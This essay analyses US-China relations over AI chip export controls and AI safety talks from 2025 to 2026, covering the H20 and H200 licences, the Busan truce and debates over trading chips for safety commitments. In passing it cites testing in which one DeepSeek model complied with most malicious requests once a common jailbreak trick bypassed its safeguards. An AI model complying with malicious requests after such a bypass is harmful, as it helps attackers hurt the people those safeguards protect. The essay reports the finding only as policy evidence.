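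The H20 ban lasted three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Washington had made the sales part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. China makes most of the world's supply of these magnets, which go into cars, missiles and wind turbines, and had required export licences for them since April. Washington was now negotiating over technology protection in trade talks, which it had refused to do at the Geneva AI talks a year earlier. China had got this concession by withholding magnets.

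In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and the MI308 in China. He said he had first asked for 20 percent. Critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and that a chip too dangerous to sell does not become safer when the government takes a share of the revenue. A Chinese official could fairly have concluded that Washington did not take its own security argument very seriously.

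Chinese companies bought very few of the chips. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, nearly all of it before the ban. In the quarter that ended in October, with licences available, it sold about $50 million. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider track the chip or shut it down. Nvidia said it did not. By late September the regulator had "once again" told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

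American rhetoric may have contributed to Beijing's decision to discourage chip purchases. The day after Nvidia's announcement, Lutnick said on television that the United States was not selling China its best, second-best or third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that senior Chinese officials had found this insulting and that regulators had then moved to discourage purchases. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing had other reasons to act. Still, it describes an American official's remarks changing the Chinese government's actions. No one has shown that the essays by Aschenbrenner or Amodei did the same. The reported effect was on chip purchases, though, not on talks about AI risk.

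### The American and Chinese plans of July 2025

Washington published its AI Action Plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race", on 23 July, nine days after Nvidia's announcement. The plan recommended that the United States counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that set AI rules, export American AI systems to its allies, and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also called for government researchers to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. To address extreme risks, it called for the government to test how useful powerful models would be for cyber attacks and for making biological weapons. American officials had wanted to discuss such risks in Geneva, but the plan did not propose talks with China about them.

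In a recommendation that bore directly on the H20, the plan suggested using features that verify an advanced chip's location, to keep smugglers from moving it to a forbidden country. Some members of Congress wanted to make such features compulsory. The Chinese regulator cited those American calls for tracking when it summoned Nvidia eight days after the plan came out. Location checks are not the same as a secret off switch, but the American proposals gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion.

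China published its own plan three days after the American one. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China hoped to base in the city. He said governments needed to balance development against safety, and complained about chip shortages and limits on the exchange of talent. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The action plan covered risk assessment and safety standards, but gave at least as much space to data, infrastructure and help for poorer countries.

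Li's proposal shows that China was willing to discuss AI governance on terms it had chosen. It is weaker evidence of whether China would discuss dangerous models with American officials, because a new organisation in Shanghai would have raised China's standing among developing countries without requiring any Chinese company to slow down. Even so, a government trying to avoid talking about AI rules would not normally offer to host an organisation that discusses them.

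Some Chinese scholars read the American plan as hostile and still wanted cooperation. In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, Lu and Cai (2025) described Trump's AI policy as centred on national security and "America First", with as little regulation as possible. They still saw considerable room for cooperation on AI safety, international standards and preventing the spread of intelligent weapons. The article appeared in a Chinese academic journal that October, so it is evidence of what scholars could argue in public, not of what the leadership had decided.

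### The subsidiaries rule and the Busan truce

For years, a Chinese company on the US Entity List could often keep buying American goods through a subsidiary that was not on it. BIS closed this gap on 29 September 2025 with its "affiliates rule", which extended the restrictions to any company in which listed companies together held at least a 50 percent stake. The rule covered thousands of firms that BIS had never named, and exporters now had to investigate who owned their customers.

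MOFCOM answered on 9 October with its most ambitious export controls so far. A foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. China had adopted the principle of the American foreign direct product rule, but applied it to minerals instead of chip technology. MOFCOM also said it would review applications case by case if the materials were for logic chips of the 14-nanometre generation or better, or for AI research with possible military uses. BIS had also used 14 nanometres as one of its thresholds in October 2022. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff the next day, 10 October.

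The two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the controls of 9 October, issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States would cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by ten percentage points and suspend the affiliates rule for a year. DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025) gives the last day of the suspension as 9 November 2026.

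Washington had now openly exchanged an export control for a Chinese concession. This matters for the bargaining explanation because, after Busan, Beijing knew it could win relief from controls by threatening the supply of minerals. It had never won relief by discussing AI safety, and it no longer had much reason to try.

The White House list does not mention AI risk. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), Xi named AI as a subject on which the two countries could usefully work together, along with illegal immigration and telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. He said that the departments responsible should "strengthen dialogue and exchanges". The same account says that the presidents agreed to enhance cooperation in "economic, trade, energy and other fields", but it does not name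 AI as part of that agreement.

### The H200 and the conditions attached to it

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, JD Supra reports. He wrote that Xi had responded positively. The H200 was Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. It uses the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is about 15,840, more than six times the H20's. Its memory is also faster than the H100's or the H20's.

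BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory can transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must meet a long list of conditions:

- American customers must have enough supply, and production for China must not take factory capacity from chips meant for them.
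- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, so that a blacklisted company cannot use the chips remotely, and the seller must list remote users in China and several other countries.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test the chips there before export.

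The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. If Nvidia shipped an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, BIS would still refuse the licence by default. The chip must therefore go to an American laboratory before it is shipped to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the administration introduced a tariff on chips in the same performance range alongside the rule. Because the chips pass through the United States, the government could collect its 25 percent when they entered the country and avoid taxing them as exports.

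American officials continued to discuss tighter limits. In March, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that they were considering a cap for each Chinese company that would also count AMD's comparable chip. On 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* lists Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com among them and reports that each licence covered up to 75,000 chips. Ten full licences would cover 750,000 chips, which together would have a little under half the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Nvidia had not yet delivered any of the chips, according to Aaj TV's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

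### Why Beijing held back

The delay was partly China's doing. In December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, his AI adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200 and had outfoxed the American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to bring the chip in, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large internet companies. In May, The Next Web reported that Beijing had told its technology companies to wait. The government seems to have wanted to control how many chips came in, who got them and when.

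Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives the fullest account of the Chinese reasons. It is by three research assistants at a Shanghai centre and is not a government statement, but it is close to what officials were saying. They argue that sending the chips through the United States for testing increased Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. Such a processor has about 80 billion transistors, and a buyer has no practical way to check them all for a hidden circuit. Under the BIS rule, the laboratory only has to confirm a chip's performance, usually from a sample. Nobody has produced public evidence of a backdoor in Nvidia's chips, and the company would lose much of its foreign business if someone found one. But Reuters had reported in August 2025 that American officials secretly placed tracking devices in some AI server shipments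 to catch smugglers, so a Chinese official could not easily dismiss the possibility that Americans would interfere with a shipment in transit.

The Fudan researchers object to the payment on principle as well as over its cost. They write that by accepting it, China could appear to let the United States keep extracting value from Chinese computing infrastructure and to recognise Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. Trump said as he left Beijing that China had not approved purchases "because they chose not to". The researchers counter that American officials were blaming the buyers for delays that American conditions had caused. Both explanations are probably partly right, since the conditions were onerous and the Chinese government had also told companies to hold off.

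China also wanted to protect its own chipmakers. Chinese companies supplied more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in the domestic market in 2025, according to the Fudan researchers, and DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips. Most Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia's hardware because they had written their software for it. If they had been able to buy the H200 freely, they would have done so, and Huawei would have lost revenue and the practical experience it needed to improve. American policy had made it easier for Beijing to argue for domestic chips. Washington had allowed the H20, banned it and allowed it again within four months, and a company that plans a data centre around a chip needs to know it can still buy that chip next year.

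Laurie Chen of Reuters reported in May 2026 that shortages of computing power had forced many Chinese AI services to limit how much people could use them, while China's chip factories were struggling to increase production. Most of the companies running those services would have preferred to buy American chips, but Beijing was making them accept slower growth so that China could build a chip supply that Washington could not cut off.

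### Did China want talks in order to get chips?

McGuire thought China wanted the Geneva talks as a way to obtain technology. The H200 offer makes the simplest version of that view hard to defend. Washington offered the chips without asking for any commitment on AI safety, and five months later Beijing was still telling companies to wait. If Beijing had gone to Geneva mainly to get Nvidia's chips, it would surely have taken them more quickly when they were offered without talks.

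A defender of the bargaining explanation could answer that China turned down finished chips because it was holding out for what it wants more, the means to make its own. There is good evidence for this. Beijing reportedly asked in 2025 for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own processors. In the spring of 2026 it was protesting against the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would press American allies to adopt tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told Chen that the summit was a crucial chance for Beijing to get Washington to stop the bill.

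Beijing may also have been holding out for a better chip. The news site Domino Theory reported in May that Washington had not agreed to sell the B30A, a more advanced processor that Nvidia had planned for China. A buyer who appears indifferent often gets better terms. But this explanation is nearly impossible to test, because either eagerness or indifference from China would count as evidence that it wanted the chip.

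Either version has to explain why China would need talks on AI risk at all, since trade talks had already brought back the H20 and suspended the affiliates rule. If Beijing had cared about the AI channel only as a way to get technology, it should have lost interest by the end of 2025. Instead, according to one source briefed on the matter whom Chen cites, China floated a formal AI dialogue before the May 2026 summit. It proposed that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, lead it. Bessent was already leading the American discussions on AI, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, and Liao was his natural counterpart. So although both men also negotiated on trade, their selection doesn't necessarily mean that China wanted to keep chips within reach.

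The Fudan article calls the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue, but the same pages explain why China should be cautious about buying. That would be odd if the complaints about chips were meant to secure more of them for data centres. It makes sense if the authors resent Washington's power to decide what China may have, because a conditional offer leaves that power in place. This supports a modified form of the controls explanation, in which controls damage trust even after Washington relaxes them. It also means that the easing of 2025 and 2026 does not show how China would have behaved if Washington had never imposed controls.

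### Who failed to schedule a second meeting

The Fudan researchers write that after Trump took office, the second round of AI talks was "never placed on the agenda". The phrase doesn't specify who should have put it there. Neither government publicly proposed a date in 2025.

The most direct testimony comes from Sullivan, who says he met indifference in Trump's incoming team. He has a reason to credit his own administration and blame the next one, but he was already calling for such talks two days before the inauguration, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his view that Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI.

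The new administration's conduct also supports him. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from an American government laboratory, Camp and Bachman (2025) took Vance's remarks as a sign that Washington was moving away from multilateral AI governance. The Paris summit is not conclusive evidence, because a government can reject global rules and still want a private channel to a rival. But the Action Plan that July did not propose such a channel.

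Threat narratives may partly explain the lack of talks, but the language of an AI race may have discouraged Washington more than Beijing. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that formal AI governance talks with China had almost no support among American policymakers. He said they saw a winner-takes-all race and thought the United States had to accelerate to win it (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*). Sacks was still warning in January 2026 that America could lose the race through "pessimism" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

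Poor relations do not explain why the United States and China held no official AI talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held five rounds of trade talks between May and October 2025, during a tariff war, and either side could have asked for a day on AI. China also held official AI talks with Britain, and in May 2025 the two governments agreed to "maintain communication and coordination" on AI. Unofficial meetings with Americans continued too. Tsinghua CISS (2025), a security research centre in Beijing, describes a November meeting of more than 30 people in Dubai, where experts worked through scenarios and discussed what each country meant by "loss of control".

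Beijing did not press very hard for talks either. Xi's remark in Busan was brief, and Chinese leaders saw AI risk as a longer-term issue, according to Sullivan. The clearest Chinese call for official talks came from Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. He urged their revival at Davos in January 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*.

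On this evidence, Washington bears most of the responsibility for the gap in talks. It had an agreement in principle to meet again and a former official's advice to use it, but showed no public interest in doing so for more than a year. The lack of a meeting is therefore weak evidence of Chinese reluctance, since nobody seems to have invited China to one.

Washington changed its mind in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, a new American model. In April its developer, Anthropic, disclosed that Mythos had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and banks and governments hurried to strengthen their defences. Officials who had paid little attention to AI safety began to consider testing models before release, and then opening a channel with Beijing. The chips that Washington had agreed to sell were still undelivered, and China had not publicly made their delivery a condition for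 talks.

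## Spring and summer 2026: the argument over trading chips for safety

On 6 May 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI. According to Domino Theory, American specialists immediately began to argue about what such talks should mean for the chip controls. Some wanted to loosen the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, others wanted to tighten them to make China more willing to compromise, and a third group wanted to keep chips out of the talks. The dispute stemmed largely from different explanations of why China had been reluctant.

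### Chips as payment

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued for trading chip controls for a safety agreement with China. He had supported the controls in The Washington Post when they were new, but began to doubt them after DeepSeek's success in 2025 and a visit to China. The Wire China summarized his view as being that the controls have failed and that the two countries need a safety agreement like those the United States and the Soviet Union reached on nuclear weapons. He told the magazine that the controls were "an act of aggression". Since they had not stopped China from building powerful AI, he saw no reason for Washington to refuse to compromise on them.

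In a podcast debate with McGuire that spring, the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he attributed China's reluctance to the export controls. He argued that in 2022 Washington had to choose whether to treat China or the spread of AI to terrorists and rogue states as the main danger, because China would not help police the technology elsewhere while Washington was cutting it off from chips.

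McGuire replied that Biden's officials had considered working with China and decided against it. They thought the United States could build a lasting lead, and that managing AI jointly with Beijing would be much riskier. They also doubted that Beijing would cooperate in good faith, given its suspicion of arms control. So officials who wrote the controls already believed the prior-distrust explanation. But they never tested their prediction, so nobody can know how Beijing would have answered an offer in 2022.

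Mallaby mainly wanted China to agree to limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can strip the safeguards out of such a model, and its developer cannot cut off someone who is using it for an attack. He based his proposal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets countries without nuclear weapons have civilian nuclear power if they do not build a bomb. The United States and China would supply AI to other countries as long as they used it safely and did not release dangerous models openly.

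It is unclear what Washington would offer in such a trade. If the controls have failed, the United States would lose little by lifting them, but China would also gain little. Mallaby accepted in the debate that the chip shortage was having some effect, so lifting the controls would presumably give China something. But by May 2026 Beijing had spent months holding back purchases of the H200, so it apparently did not want American chips at any price.

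China would also give up a lot. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that Chinese companies release nearly all their models openly, to get them adopted at home and abroad. They expect Beijing to see any pressure to stop as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry. Mallaby was encouraged by how seriously people in Beijing and Hangzhou discussed keeping AI under human control, but they were academics and company leaders, who could not commit the government.

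Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, objects to the idea of trading chips for safety. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he argues that making advanced AI safe is an unsolved and changing problem, and that a government will not make real progress on it as a half-hearted concession to another country. He says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to bargain.

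His argument is persuasive about research, because a government that did not care about the results could keep its promise by producing a few useless reports. It is less persuasive about restraint, such as not publishing a model's weights, because anyone can check whether a company has published them, whatever its motives. A trade for limits on open-weight models is therefore more practical than one for safety research, although China would probably demand more in return.

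### Pressure first

McGuire proposed nearly the opposite. He saw three ways to change Beijing's attitude: let China catch up and hope it cooperates, widen the American lead, or wait for an AI crisis as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis. He recommended the second, which he called "maximum pressure". Washington would stop China from buying, smuggling or remotely renting American chips, and from making its own with American equipment. It could still hold talks with Beijing, but only about safety, not the export controls.

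He expected this to work because a China far behind would feel threatened by American AI and would value even modest limits on it enough to negotiate. He also expected China to keep its side of an agreement, for fear that the United States would use its better models to detect and punish cheating.

McGuire estimates that China is about eight months behind, and thinks much tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. In their debate, Mallaby put the current gap at three to six months. Fudan University researchers cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. These estimates are hard to compare, since a gap in months depends on which tests one uses, and models with similar votes may differ greatly on difficult work. They can also leave out models that companies have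 not released to the public, such as Anthropic's Mythos that April. Eight months is a reasonable but imprecise estimate.

McGuire also estimates that China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026. In the podcast he said that, on generous assumptions, Huawei alone would produce about 4 percent as much as Nvidia. Both can be true only if Nvidia produces no more than half of the US total, which is possible because Google and Amazon also design AI chips. The lower figure may instead rest on less generous assumptions about Huawei. Either way, China produces far less AI computing power than the US, and McGuire expects its disadvantage in chip quality to grow. He said that Nvidia's best chip was about five times better than Huawei's and, based on Huawei's own plans, would be 17 times better within two years.

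The 2 percent figure covers what China makes, which is less than what its developers use. McGuire himself said that DeepSeek could legally train a model entirely on American companies' cloud computers, and that the H200 sales then under discussion might match a whole year of Chinese production. His forecast of 18 to 24 months assumes that Chinese developers stay within eight months mainly by using American chips and copying American models, so cutting them off should widen the gap a good deal. If they stay close mainly through good engineering, the gap will widen much less.

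Even if McGuire is right about the gap, China might not become more willing to negotiate. It has long stayed out of nuclear arms control on the grounds that it has far fewer warheads than the United States, and that Washington and Moscow should make deep cuts first. The American and Soviet record is mixed. The two countries agreed to a hotline and a partial test ban in 1963, while the United States was well ahead, which fits McGuire's view. But they first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. It is also unclear why the United States, if it had a two-year lead, would accept the limits on its own AI that are supposed to attract China.

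Mythos is probably the best recent evidence for McGuire's view. An American company made a sudden advance, and within weeks the two governments were discussing talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China had been that far ahead. But Washington had been the less interested side until then, so the new model may have overcome American reluctance rather than Chinese.

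### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, came out on 14 May, the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped "distillation attacks", in which Chinese developers use fake accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, Washington has failed to act or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese military hackers use them against American infrastructure, and cheap Chinese data centres have spread through poorer countries.

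Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also argues that Chinese developers were already less careful, and cites as evidence that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. An American government body had found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

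These figures are worrying, but they do not show that a close race caused the carelessness. Even with a large lead over China, American companies would still race each other, so Anthropic would have nearly as much reason as before to release a model ahead of OpenAI or Google. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, questions whether a big American lead would make AI safer.

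The paper's other claim is that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. In its favourable scenario, Washington has "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade. This is close to McGuire's argument and has the same problem, which is that China may not respond to weakness by negotiating. It also expects agreement to come after an American victory, much as Aschenbrenner's essay did two years earlier. Anthropic says it supports talking to Chinese AI experts about safety and respects the Chinese people, and it rejects the word "race" because the competition has no finish line. The company would also benefit commercially if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips.

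### What Triolo objected to

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, answered Anthropic in an online essay that Domino Theory quotes. His two objections support different explanations of China's reluctance.

The first was that Anthropic had not explained how closer work on safety could survive the diplomatic consequences of "sharper competitive denial". If Washington cut off more chips, Beijing might refuse to cooperate even if American companies wrote about China politely. In a footnote, Ding agrees that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation on safety. He thinks this may matter especially if governments come to rely on features built into chips to check what developers are doing. He allows that the controls might still be justified, but says their supporters should acknowledge the harm to cooperation.

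Triolo's second objection was that publicly describing Chinese progress as dependent on "illicit extraction, loopholes, and authoritarian ambition" would make technical talks on safety harder. The description would have this effect even if Washington never adopted Anthropic's recommendations, because Chinese engineers would still read that their success came from theft.

In theory, if Anthropic had recommended the same policies in neutral language, the second objection would have largely disappeared and the first would have remained. But many Chinese readers would have reacted in much the same way, because a leading American company would still have been asking its government to slow China down. Such a paper may alarm Beijing mainly as a sign of future controls, in which case its tone matters less than how likely it is to influence policy.

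Chinese reactions partly support this. Eleven days after the paper came out, the Fudan researchers wrote an article that included a picture of it, captioned as Anthropic's call for measures to slow China's AI development. They cited the paper, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and a White House memorandum on distillation as evidence of pressure in Washington for tighter controls. They summarised the paper's argument quite neutrally and did not call it insulting to China. In a separate commentary, the same Fudan centre interpreted Amodei's warnings about catastrophic risk as partly a way to build investors' confidence before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

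American writing about AI reaches a large Chinese public. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* estimates that more than a million people in China read Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, and that hundreds of thousands read *Situational Awareness*. Both were freely available in mainland China. But the only attention AI Frontiers found from state-linked bodies was from one state media outlet, which picked up two of the four texts studied, and a state-backed think tank, which discussed a third. The wide readership is consistent with the explanation that threat rhetoric made China reluctant in AI risk talks, but there is still little sign that the essays affected officials.

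### Keeping chips out of the room

Other Americans thought talks could succeed without an agreement on chips. Singer opposed trading chips for safety, but thought China had begun to take extreme risks more seriously since the Geneva meeting. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had developed its own tests for such risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the tests had produced results similar to his company's. Singer wanted the governments to compare how they test models, including how they organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave. They would not share specialist biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract dangerous information.

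His evidence comes from a laboratory, though, and Chinese engineers could agree completely with their American colleagues about dangerous models while the diplomats leading their delegation still protested about chips. Singer also wanted the US government to work closely with American AI companies to prepare for the talks. These would presumably include Anthropic, which was campaigning for tighter export controls.

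MacCarthy and Schonander went further and proposed that specialists from both governments meet regularly to compare methods, not to negotiate. They would discuss how to deal with a short list of risks: cyber attacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Export controls, limits on Chinese open-weight models and Chinese access to the best American models would stay off the agenda. They also argued that Washington should not use safety talks to limit Chinese AI by other means, the fear Beijing had expressed most often.

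Sheehan calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did. He thinks Americans should want even an adversary to adopt, for example, a technique that would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. He does not expect either side to trust the other's promises, but he thinks that after enough technical discussion, each can tell whether the other has thought seriously about a risk.

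All this assumes the two governments can keep safety separate from export controls, which the US itself did not do that summer. On 12 June the US government used an export control order to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), the concern was that foreign adversaries and others might get around Fable's safeguards. Washington soon lifted the restriction on Fable but reserved Mythos, the stronger model, for approved American users. Washington may have had good reasons, but its order, like Biden's diffusion rule, used an export control to deal with a safety problem, so a Chinese negotiator could fairly ask why he should treat the two separately.

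Some American supporters of talks also gave Beijing reason to be careful about what it shared. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that talks would help Washington see where China was succeeding and failing. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her asking whether the United States wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was trying to persuade sceptical Americans, but a Chinese official who read this in a Hong Kong newspaper would have had good reason to send diplomats instead of engineers. Her remark shows how words could harm the talks better than most of the famous essays do, because it was about the purpose of the talks.

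Some Americans were also unwilling to accept limits. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to Beijing but avoiding binding commitments and anything else that looks like a summit achievement. Trump said after the summit that it was hard to agree on guardrails while the two countries were competing.

The Asia Society paper adds a cause that has little to do with chips or rhetoric. It argues that neither government has an institution that both understands advanced models and has authority over them. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with the leading companies but cannot stop them from releasing a model. In April the White House removed the center's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. China has many agencies with some responsibility for AI, but none with clear authority to evaluate the most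 advanced models. A dialogue could therefore produce very little even if both presidents wanted it to succeed. This is a good explanation of why talks might stall once they had begun, but a weaker one of why two years passed without any.

### Conditions, complaints and advice

Whether Beijing itself was asking for chips depends on which Chinese statements one counts. American writers have often treated formal conditions, complaints and scholars' advice alike as evidence that China would talk about safety only in exchange for chips. In a formal condition, a government says it will not meet or sign unless the other side does something specific. A complaint objects to what the other side has done but sets no such terms. A scholar's advice may reveal what officials are thinking, but it doesn't commit them.

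China stated no conditions when it announced the AI dialogue on 19 May 2026. In 2023, by contrast, it had clearly stated one when it refused a meeting of defence ministers while its own minister was under US sanctions. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had held constructive discussions and agreed to start government talks, but he did not mention chips. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety and said that the two countries should check the brakes before setting off, as AI Safety in China reports.

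Chips do not seem to have been a major subject at the summit either. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they were not, while Trump said first that they had not come up and then that they had. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes their low profile partly to Beijing feeling less urgency about getting the controls relaxed as China moved towards making its own chips. China may have set conditions in private, or may have planned to raise them when Washington asked for commitments. But it agreed to talks without a public American promise to relax the controls.

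When Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies in summer 2026, MOFCOM accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". The complaint resembled China's protest at Geneva two years earlier. Both show that Beijing resents the restrictions, but in neither case did it make further talks conditional on lifting them.

The Fudan researchers come closer to setting a condition for talks when they call chips a readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity. Delivered chips are easier to check than a government's seriousness about safety, which nobody can observe directly. But the test is a poor one because Beijing was itself discouraging purchases, so either government could be responsible for a missing delivery. The researchers, who do not speak for the government, did not want talks to wait for the result. They expected gradual, technical discussions about chips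 to continue alongside the dialogue, and thought talking had value even while wider cooperation was impossible.

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the same centre, gave firmer advice about who should write the rules. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" systems for assessing risk or reviewing technology that the United States had designed alone. She also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI and open models. More chips would not resolve her concern about who writes the rules. That concern also applies to Singer's proposal, because American experts who offered to share their testing methods might seem to Chinese officials to be setting the standard for everyone.

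Xiao Qian, deputy director of the security research centre at Tsinghua University, argued in May that the idea of an AI race increased mistrust and gave developers the wrong incentives. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published on 3 September, Xiao (2026) recommended that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. She also wanted more moderate narratives that did not present every advance in AI as part of a strategic rivalry. She presented both measures as ways to help the talks, not as requirements for holding them, and did not say which mattered more.

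Washington could have met her request on chip controls by changing the date of a new rule, without lifting the existing ones. Her request for milder narratives would be harder to meet, because the White House can ask its own officials to speak more carefully but has little control over what senators, think tanks and AI companies publish. She also faulted Beijing, writing that it had not publicly explained what it wanted from the dialogue and had left the United States to shape much of the agenda.

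## May to December 2026: official talks resume while controls tighten

Trump left Beijing in May 2026 with an agreement that the two governments would hold talks on AI, but few of the details were settled. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement, then said nothing more about it in public for two months. According to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He also said they could start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about 18.

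The delay is weak evidence of Chinese reluctance. In late July both governments were still discussing the agenda, the location and who would go besides Bessent. One of Reuters' sources expected Chinese officials to spend another month deciding which ministries should attend. That is slow, but the Geneva meeting had taken six months to arrange.

Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed Beijing as well as Washington. By July, Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the most powerful Chinese models because they worried about Mythos's potential for hacking. Sullivan said that Chinese leaders had found talk of losing control over AI rather abstract in 2024. A model that can break into a bank is a much more concrete threat, so their new interest supports his view that they had earlier doubted the danger. But they may have feared Mythos mainly as an American weapon. Washington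 had reserved it for approved American users, so Chinese banks could not use it to check their own software.

Analysts told Reuters that Beijing wanted to discuss Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models. They did not mention chips. One source said China wanted technical rather than political discussions, as the Americans said they had wanted in Geneva. Neither the analysts nor the source spoke for the Chinese government, but their accounts don't fit the idea that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to get chips.

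### Accusations and retaliation during the summer

American officials kept pressuring China while preparing for the talks. On 21 July Bessent said on television that the United States was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, and called this unacceptable. He presumably meant signs that Chinese developers had trained their models on the answers of American ones. He promised to look into it within days or weeks. That summer he also raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and MOFCOM replied with its charge of "AI hegemonism".

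Washington was also holding back. Reuters reported that American officials had put off blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies they had flagged as security risks, because they did not want to escalate tensions. If officials avoided the measures most likely to anger Beijing, the talks' survival that summer does not show how Beijing would have reacted to them.

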